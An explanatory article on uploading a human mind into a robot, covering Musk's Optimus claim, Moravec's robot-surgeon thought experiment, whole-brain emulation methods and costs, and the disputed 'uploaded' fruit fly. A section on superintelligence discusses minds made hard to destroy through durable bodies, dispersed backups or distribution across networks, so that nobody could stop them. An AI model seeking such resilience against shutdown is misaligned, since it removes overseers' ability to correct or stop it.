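# Moving a human mind into a robot, and the risk of a superintelligence whose body is hard to destroy

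## What it means to move a mind into a robot

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy or move a person's mind into a machine, which would then remember, think and act as that person did. Nobody has done it. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, discussed the idea at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 6 November 2025. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Neuralink* (2026), a shareholder asked whether Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could house a human consciousness. Musk replied that a Neuralink implant might one day take an "approximate snapshot" of a person's mind for upload to an Optimus body, and that this was "probably less than 20 years" away. *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that he also said the result would not match the original exactly, though it would come "pretty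 close".

Musk claimed less than some of the coverage reported. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he forecast commercial viability within twenty years, but in Alleyne's transcription he says only that the technology "becomes possible". His record on Optimus is a reason to discount the date as well. He had earlier promised "low production" of the robot by 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and in January 2026 he was still warning that the early rate would be "agonizingly slow". Those delays concern a robot that already exists. Neuralink's implant, which seven people had received by June 2025, lets them operate a computer or telephone by thought, which is very far from recording a mind. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called the whole promise bad science fiction.

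*Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, describes how its author first found brain emulation absurd but, after a year's research, came to think it plausible that today's readers will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within "the next few decades". Moving a particular person's mind into a walking robot would take more than running some human brain on a computer, which is all the forecast covers.

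### Moravec's robot surgeon

The idea took its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988), a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected machines to overtake people in every field and wanted a way for people to keep up. Others had come close before him. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people trading their bodies for machinery and eventually their brain cells for synthetic parts. G. M. Martin's "Brief proposal on immortality" (1971), quoted in Prisco (2010), looked forward to "post-somatic" hybrids of biology and electronics. Moravec added a procedure, which he described again in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book.

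In Hans Moravec's thought experiment, a patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with a numbed skull. A computer beside the patient has the capacity of a human brain but no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, using magnetic resonance to build a three-dimensional chemical map and arrays of antennas to detect the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are generally wired, to write a program that models this layer of tissue. The program runs on a small part of the computer and receives the same inputs as the tissue. The surgeon and patient compare the outputs of the two, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.

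The patient then tests the program by pressing a button, which makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer's own signals with the program's. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer, whose output no longer goes anywhere. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and begins on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the hand rests in the brainstem. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens the eyes of a robot body, which the computer now controls.

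In an earlier essay, Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons, and tiny relays can switch each clump out of the brain. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, according to Asimov Press, so that version calls for about 860 million such operations, one after another. Moravec let readers treat this as a thought experiment but said he considered it a real possibility. Either way, the story assumes a scanner that can read the chemistry of living tissue without harming it, and a theory good enough to turn the reading into a working program. It also assumes its most contested result, that the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. Moravec writes this into the scene, and no experiment supports it.

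### Four routes

People mean four different things by putting a mind in a robot, and the surgeon's procedure is one of them. They differ in what moves and what stays behind, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

In remote control, the brain stays alive in its skull and sends only signals to the robot, through an implant that turns part of its activity into commands. This already happens on a small scale. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, moves a cursor by thought, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. Jin (2026), in *Neuralink + Optimus = кибер-тело за $60 000*, reports that patients also control robots this way and that Musk wants to pair the implant with Optimus parts so that paralysed people can walk. An operator loses only a machine if the robot is destroyed, but still dies when the human body does, however good the robot is.

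Bernal's main proposal was to move the brain and discard the rest of the body. He pictured a short cylinder of very rigid, probably fibrous material, in which the brain sits in circulating fluid while an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box connected to periscopes, telescopes and microscopes, and the motor nerves work a set of appendages built like those of a crustacean. Bernal guessed that a person might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years this way, but not forever, because the brain cells would still die. Moravec considered the same transplant and rejected it. He thought it would remove most of our physical limits but leave the largest one, "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain".

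Scan-and-copy moves information but no tissue. Instruments record the brain, a computer runs a model built from the record, and the original stays behind, alive or dead depending on the method. The methods that can now map a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, need a dead brain because laboratories fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Musk's snapshot is also a form of scan-and-copy, but his subject would presumably survive, so both the original and the copy could claim to be the same person. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that even a copy that behaved identically would be a new entity. Moravec had already answered that objection in 1986, asserting that "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original".

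Moravec's surgeon uses gradual replacement, which moves the brain's functions a piece at a time and leaves behind only waste tissue and a dying body. Bernal had the same idea about single cells, and held that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic device would not break the continuity of consciousness. Much of the method's appeal is that no moment looks like a death. Yet by the end of the operation the surgeon has recorded and destroyed every layer of the brain, much as a scan-and-copy laboratory would, and has produced the same sort of program. Anyone who has a program can duplicate it, store it or run it faster. Remote control and the housed brain don't allow this, since both leave the person dependent on one mortal organ.

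### Emulation and simulation

The outcome of the two program-based routes depends on what kind of program they produce. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but its internal workings may differ. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. A whole-brain emulation does this for an entire brain, and an upload is an emulation made from a particular person's brain and meant to carry on that person's mind.

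Their example is a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, trained on a person's diary. It can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and the model has no other information about the person. An emulation would include any physical trace the memory left in the brain, so it could retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

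Moravec did not make this distinction. His 1986 essay describes several gentler alternatives to surgery, including a computer worn like a pair of glasses. It records its owner's behaviour for a lifetime, and perhaps the owner's brainwaves, until it can predict every response and fool the owner's friends on the telephone. When the owner dies, the computer is put into a mechanical body and takes over. Moravec presents this as another way to transfer a mind, but by the definitions above it is a simulation, built from an unusually full record of the owner's behaviour. Such a robot would be much easier to build than an upload, and convincing the owner's friends would be very weak evidence that anyone had moved into it.

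The line between emulation and simulation is less sharp than the diary example suggests, because it depends so much on the level chosen. The robot surgeon checks only that the program for each layer passes on the right signals, so what happens inside the layer could be quite different from the original. In the 1986 version, the surgeon sometimes merges several clumps of neurons into "a single equivalent but more efficient program". The result is an emulation at the scale of clumps and a simulation below that scale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the field's central unsolved problems is determining which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Asimov Press' essay proposes a minimum: the wiring between neurons, some of the brain's other cells and its hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model of any brain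 has all of these.

### Superintelligence and three kinds of "indestructible"

A faithful upload of an ordinary person would have an ordinary person's abilities. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It might begin as an AI that was never human, or as an upload that somebody then speeds up and alters. Moravec's transferred patient, for example, finds a control marked "speed" and turns it up a thousandfold. Fears about a superintelligence in an indestructible robot apply in either case, but they treat three largely unrelated properties as one.

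The simplest kind of hard-to-destroy body is one that nobody can break. Its durability depends on its materials and construction. Moravec complained that protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is very sensitive to radiation, and he expected robots to use better substances. Bernal's rigid cylinder is a modest step in the same direction. A mind that existed only in such a body would still be in one place, and would end if something did destroy that body.

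A robot body doesn't need to be hard to destroy if it can be replaced. Moravec's patient keeps a copy of the mind on something like magnetic tape. If an accident wrecks the machine, a blank computer reads the tape and the patient resumes, without any memory of what happened since the last backup. "With enough widely dispersed copies," Moravec writes, "your permanent death would be highly unlikely." This protection works only if no single event reaches all the copies and there is a spare machine, with someone or something to start it. Remote control offers weaker protection, because the operator can switch to another robot but has no second brain.

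Finally, a mind may have no particular body to attack. Moravec's 1986 essay describes a mind whose parts move among networked processors, so it keeps thinking while the hardware running it changes from moment to moment. Bernal had earlier described a similar arrangement of living brains, joined into a compound mind that takes in new members as old ones die and is immortal "barring cataclysmic accidents". Unlike a backup, which does nothing until a machine loads it, a distributed mind is already running at every site, so losing one site removes only part of it. Such a mind would lose very little if someone smashed a flimsy robot it was using, whereas a mind that existed only in one armoured robot, with no backup or network, could be destroyed by a single sufficiently violent blow.

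Moving a mind into a robot raises two separate questions. The first is whether the transfer would work, meaning that the mind in the robot would be conscious and the same person. The second is whether anyone could stop that mind if it were, or became, a superintelligence.

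## From a living brain to a running emulation

Laboratories have made more progress on scan-and-copy than on any other route to an upload, though so far only with animals and small pieces of human tissue. Researchers record a brain's activity during life, preserve the brain, slice and image it, trace its neurons through the images, fit a model to the results and run it on a computer. Each step works on some animal, but nobody has yet taken any animal through all of them and produced a faithful emulation, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

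The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits brain emulation into two problems. Scanning means reading the state of one particular brain: which neurons connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. Functionalization, the essay's term, means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change over time, without which even a perfect scan is useless. These rules should be much the same in everybody, so researchers can learn them from other brains and perhaps from other species.

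### Recording activity

Neurons in most animals signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A record of which cells fired and when gives modellers data that a wiring map lacks, and lets them check whether the finished model behaves like the original. Electrodes record individual spikes to the millisecond, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand cells near the probe. Calcium imaging covers many more cells. Researchers engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. The largest such recording that Zanichelli and colleagues describe covered about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to distinguish individual spikes.

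Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once with single-neuron, single-spike resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings lasted minutes to hours and were usually too slow to detect spikes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' web summary of the same report, raises the threshold to 95% and still finds no organism that meets it.

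The human brain is far harder to record. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. The glowing proteins also require genetic engineering, which rules them out in people for now. The remaining option is electrodes, and during brain surgery a single high-density probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls a complete understanding of what each neuron is doing at any given time "currently impossible". Zanichelli and colleagues go further and judge that recording every neuron in a human brain individually will never be possible.

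An Asimov Press essay calculates that sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would yield 17.2 trillion data points a second. The mouse recording produced about 2 million. The same essay estimates that data rates have risen about a thousandfold in forty years. At that pace, closing the gap would take about another ninety years, and the mouse method does not work in people anyway.

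Neuralink's N1, the implant the company was testing in 2025, would capture very little of Musk's brain activity. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons. An electrode can pick up more than one cell, but even at ten cells each, the implant would detect only one neuron in 8.4 million. It also wouldn't record which cells connect to each other or how strongly, because electrodes detect only the cells' firing. More electrodes would not fully solve the problem. A person recalls almost nothing of what they know at any given moment, so even a complete recording of brain activity, if brief, would contain little trace of most memories.

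### Preserving the brain

If memories lie in the connections, someone has to image them, which for now requires a dead brain. Brain tissue begins to break down soon after blood stops flowing, so preservation has to hold its structure in place before that happens. Aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, do this by binding proteins to one another. Another method is to store the brain at very low temperature, and some practitioners combine the two. Researchers routinely begin the process before death in laboratory animals, but the law forbids this with people, so a team must wait for a declaration of death and then work fast.

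The field calls this biostasis when the aim is to revive the person later. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in the field between April and June 2025. Of the 46 people they invited, 22 replied. The survey asked how long after cardiac arrest it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses back to their cells, even with perfect future technology, if cooling began within minutes. Most respondents put the point of even odds between three hours and five days. This uncertainty matters in practice because many people die far from any team that could preserve them. Respondents listed distance among the three likeliest causes of failure, along with poor execution and methods that may be inadequate even in ideal conditions.

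They agreed more about memory. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 (81%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than of molecular details. The same proportion would accept a traceable connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) as good evidence that a brain's memories had survived preservation. Four respondents said no such indirect measure could convince them.

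These figures are weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe. McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks, and several of the authors work for preservation organisations, including Alcor and Nectome. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Respondents thought emulation would probably arrive before any other way of reviving a preserved brain, but they disagreed about whether an emulation would count as reviving anyone.

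Better evidence would come from reading a memory out of a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on emulation, says a $100,000 grand prize for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from static brain data has yet to be won. Until someone does it, the claim that a good enough map contains a person's memories is a well-supported hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. It is equally uncertain how much damage a memory can survive. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The cells still responded to the same orientations as before, but nobody knows whether memories are as robust.

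### Slicing and imaging

The next step is to cut the preserved brain into slices and image each one with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy.

A human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the one-cubic-millimetre sample is between 0.00007% and 0.0001% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in their text, which is right for a brain at the top of that range. A table in the same report gives 0.000001%, which is 70 to 100 times too small. The table probably shows the fraction, one millionth, with a percent sign added by mistake.

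That cubic millimetre produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes. For a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. They assume two bytes for each point in the image. The web summary gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which is what one byte per point would produce. One recent compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing. If it worked as well on a whole human brain, it would reduce the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes to 16 to 22 exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

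Imaging time is a bigger problem than storage. At present speeds, imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Light microscopes are simpler but cannot normally resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for synapses. Expansion microscopy gets around this by soaking the tissue in a polymer that swells until the synapses are large enough to see. One team used it to image a millionth of a cubic centimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. At that rate, a single microscope would need about 740,000 years to image a human brain, so expansion microscopy would still require a vast number of machines.

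An electron micrograph shows the shape of a synapse but very little about its molecules, such as which chemical it releases and which receptors lie on the other side. These affect how strongly the synapse acts and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Expansion microscopy supplies more of this information because expanded tissue takes fluorescent dyes that mark specific proteins, about twenty of them in the best current work. X-ray imaging is faster. A group of synchrotron laboratories in Asia and the Pacific has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, which would image a human brain in two to three years, but its resolution of 0.3 micrometres is too coarse to show individual synapses.

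### Tracing the neurons

Software follows each neuron from image to image and assembles a three-dimensional map. It mistakenly splits some neurons into fragments and merges parts of different neurons into one, so people have to find and correct the errors. This proofreading has usually cost more than the rest of a mapping project combined. In the human sample, software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 150 million people a year of full-time work.

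The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, a 165-fold drop that took nearly forty years. Even at $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled than those of a small fish. Asimov Press estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. It calculates that a human map would cost a billion dollars only if the full cost per neuron fell to one cent, a further 10,000-fold drop from $100.

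Two recent methods make another large fall more plausible. Google's PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of neuron reconstructions that people had already corrected, assesses whether a proposed join between two fragments looks biologically plausible, and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, makes neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins, so that each has its own colour code and software can match fragments even across gaps. In a test on mouse hippocampus, this improved automatic tracing eightfold over single-colour methods. It requires using a virus to deliver genes to the neurons while the animal is alive, which would be a serious obstacle to using it on a person.

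### From a map to a model

A finished map is a list of cells and connections, and nothing in it moves. To make it run, modellers give every cell an equation. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest in use. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a fixed threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and u drops back to rest. Each spike adds a pulse of current to every downstream neuron, scaled by the strength of the connecting synapse.

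Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input with R · I equal to 20 millivolts drives the cell to threshold in about 28 milliseconds, so it fires about 36 times a second. If the input falls to 14 millivolts, the leak balances it just short of the threshold and the cell never fires. A small error in one synaptic strength can therefore silence an active neuron.

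A wiring map doesn't give the values of τ, R or the threshold, and gives synaptic strengths only indirectly. In slices of mouse cortex, researchers measured synapses electrically, then imaged them, and found that size reliably predicts strength. Where recordings of activity exist, modellers can also adjust the numbers until the model's output matches. But many different sets of numbers can produce the same output, so a good match does not prove that the model works the same way as the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off with light and measure how the others respond. They propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where both can be measured, and then use that relationship to infer the function of larger brains from structure alone. Nobody yet knows whether this will work, but the limits on recording from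 a human brain leave no obvious alternative.

More realistic neuron models need more equations. The 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the sodium and potassium currents that shape a spike. Multi-compartment models divide a neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage, so a branch can respond separately from the cell body.

In the web summary, Zanichelli and colleagues set a low bar for a minimal brain emulation. It must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level map, distinguish different cell types and run on the timescale of spikes. Its neurons can be as simple as points with no shape, such as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A model that meets these conditions may still be a poor emulation, so its faithfulness has to be measured separately. In one of the most advanced tests of faithfulness, a model must predict 30 seconds of activity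 in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from the preceding 10 seconds.

The conditions leave out hormones and lasting changes in wiring, both on Asimov Press' longer list. Omitting them is reasonable for a research field that needs an achievable first target, but it would be disastrous for an upload, because a person whose synapses could never change would wake in the robot with old memories and no way to form new lasting ones.

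### Running it

The computer has to do enough arithmetic to keep the model up to date, and it needs enough memory to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The estimates cover point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying them by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives 0.03 to 0.34 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations a second) and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

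The web summary's estimate for a human brain is 1 to 3 petabytes, which agrees with the earlier estimate, and about 10 exaFLOP/s, which is roughly 30 to 400 times higher. Its mouse estimate of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s scales up to 6 to 12 exaFLOP/s, consistent with its human figure. Synapses probably account for the difference from the earlier estimate. Five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments at 800 operations a millisecond would use the entire 4 million FLOP/s allowed per neuron, leaving nothing for each neuron's thousands of synapses. An ordinary program updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, even when no spike arrives. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. Very efficient software may therefore achieve the lower total, but such software is still rare, so 10 exaFLOP/s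 is the safer figure for planning.

Either amount is within reach. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 exaFLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The first 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster could theoretically perform over 100 exaFLOP/s at the lower numerical precision these estimates assume. Moving data is the harder problem. A leading graphics processor (GPU) has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the state of a human brain would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them, and every spike may have to travel between chips. Asimov Press estimates that a human brain with the simplest neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, and expects them to spend most of their time waiting for data.

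Lu and colleagues at Fudan University have already tried a simulation at this scale, running 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on about 14,000 GPUs at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real speed. They had no synaptic map, so they estimated the wiring from brain scans of one of the researchers. The scans divided the brain into voxels three millimetres across, each holding around two million neurons on average. The fitted model tracked the activity in real brain scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But we can learn almost nothing about the researcher's mind from it, because the individual connections within each voxel are statistical guesses. The project does show that the shortage of computing power is much less severe than the shortage of data.

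That could change if faithful emulation turns out to need more detail. By the same arithmetic, using 200 compartments per neuron instead of five would take about 14 exaFLOP/s, not counting synapses. Simulating learning, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells would need more computation still. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail required, which is still an open question. Simulating a brain atom by atom is infeasible for the foreseeable future, because even powerful computers can simulate only a few microseconds of a tiny piece of a cell.

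### Why the worm still has no faithful emulation

Nobody has yet written a program that reproduces the full range of behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and any modern computer can run that many model neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand. Their map had about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

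In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at this MIT brain research centre, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Experiments on worms support his conclusion. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often didn't follow the routes in the wiring diagram, because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of these signalling peptides. Many of its neurons also use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the standard spiking equations don't suit them, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few.

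The map is less definite than it looks, because White and colleagues assembled it from five animals, including a larva and a male. Later work has found that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Recording from a crawling worm is also difficult, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width each second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

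The models reflect these gaps. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project begun in 2011, has reproduced basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, links 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five types of neuron against electrical measurements and grouped the rest with them. They then used an optimisation program to choose synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity, so parts of the model may produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. Simeon and colleagues left out biological detail altogether and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted activity for about 20 time steps. Extending this to 180 steps would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

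Sceptics often treat the worm as proof that emulation is hopeless. Asimov Press replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. This is a fair explanation of why the worm lags behind the fruit fly, whose map has already supported models that reproduce feeding and grooming responses. But it covers only part of the problem, because signalling outside synapses and variation between individuals occur in other animals too. A mouse brain contains 500 to 850 identified peptides, and researchers have live sensors for only a handful. Anyone emulating a human brain would face the same gaps in the map, and could not activate its neurons one by one to find out what is missing.

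### How long it might take

Published timelines differ both because they measure different things and because some authors are more hopeful than others. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, published its estimates in May 2026.

| Goal | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse wiring map | Up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for proofreading | Wellcome Trust in 2023, cited by Asimov Press |
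| Mouse wiring map | About 5 years, $100 million | Asimov Press |
| Mouse wiring map | 10 to 15 years | McGovern Institute |
| Zebrafish or fruit fly emulation | 3 to 8 years | Asimov Press; Allen Institute |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, about $1 billion | Asimov Press |
| Human emulation | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars | Asimov Press |
| Human emulation | "likely a few decades away" | Allen Institute |

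The two estimates for small animals come from the same project, *State of Brain Emulation*, so their agreement adds no independent support. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, led the project. The Allen Institute's article is about the project, and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the project's report.

The five-year figure for the mouse map describes what a well-funded project could do with the latest methods, while the McGovern Institute's 10 to 15 years looks more like a forecast. Current funding makes the longer estimate more likely. The main American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, and cuts have already affected one of its largest projects. The $100 million figure is also optimistic. The same essay later puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of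 dollars, even if software does nearly all the proofreading. PATHFINDER processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, so a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. That may be affordable as machine time, but if people had to supervise every hour, paying them $13 an hour would use up the whole $100 million.

Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, provided that a small brain is emulated first. He allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years, which could push it to the end of the century. His budget assumes that prices keep falling. At today's equipment prices, he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. He doubts that AI will speed everything up, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. This argument is more convincing for slicing and recording than for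 tracing, where AI has already removed much of the labour. Even so, Musk's November 2025 prediction of "less than 20 years" would mean success before the end of 2045, slightly earlier than the date that Schons, a leading advocate of the research, considers optimistic.

Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, because no single brain will yield enough, so his date is not one for an upload either. In an upload, every detail that distinguishes a person would have to come from that person's own brain. Since nobody can record all of a brain's neurons in life, nearly all of that detail would have to come from the preserved tissue.

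## Connecting an emulated brain to a robot body

Embodiment means giving an emulation a body, real or simulated, through which it can sense and act. Software has to turn the body's sensor readings into activity in the emulation's sensory neurons, and activity in its output neurons into movement. Zanichelli and colleagues also include hormones and other signalling molecules, because a living brain constantly exchanges these with the rest of the body.

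The result is a closed loop. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup. Software converts readings from its cameras and touch sensors into spikes in the emulation's sensory neurons. The computer advances the brain model by a few thousandths of a second. Software then reads the output neurons and sends commands to the motors, and the arm moves. The cameras now show the hand slightly nearer the cup, and the cycle repeats. Since each movement changes the next sensation, a small error can grow until the hand misses the cup, unless the emulation corrects it as a living brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat embodiment as a test of a brain model as well as a use for one. If the body behaves differently from the original animal, something in the model is missing or wrong.

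### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that ultimately aims to emulate the human brain, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly follows taste cues across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team built the fly mostly by joining previously published models.

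The brain is a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published with colleagues in 2024. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, which come from a map of an adult fly's brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that very little else went into the model. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and delay. A connection's strength is its number of synapses in the map times a single constant, which Shiu and colleagues found by trial and error. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an otherwise critical essay, acknowledges that the model could still predict which neurons respond to a given stimulus and identify the pathways behind feeding and grooming.

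The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program calculates the forces on it and its contact with the ground. When a virtual leg or mouthpart touches sugar, the software activates the brain model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. After the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of its output neurons. Two of these, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming and feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and its new position determines what the fly senses next.

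Most of these outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon uses a handful. The model also has no nerve cord. In a real fly, according to Preserving Hope, about 15,000 neurons in the cord turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. In Eon's fly, a separate controller does this. It came with NeuroMechFly, already trained to imitate how real flies walk, and Eon modified it slightly. The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a sensible way to predict a fly's route, but it cannot show that the brain model can make a fly walk.

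Vision contributes even less. Eon added a published model of the fly's visual system, which covers 64 cell types, and fed its activity into the brain model. The company calls these signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the simulated fly does. The brain model's escape neurons do respond when its neurons for looming objects fire, but Eon has not connected that response to the body. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing, so the simulated fly's reaction to sugar, unlike a real fly's, doesn't depend on whether it has just eaten.

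### The claim of an upload

On 8 March 2026, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling it "a real uploaded animal". The coverage gave different accuracy figures, neither of which appears in Eon's technical account. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) attributes a figure of 91% for behaviour to Andregg. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reports Eon's figure as 95% for how well the virtual neurons' firing matches a real brain's.

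Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. He said the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains how the body could hide a bad brain model. NeuroMechFly's controllers already produce steady walking and grooming, so they can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. Carboncopies argues that a random signal generator, or a model of some other animal's brain, could produce much the same video. The setting could also hide a bad model, because at each moment there may be only one sensible thing for the fly to do. Preserving Hope suggests that three rules could replace the whole connectome without much visible difference: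 groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

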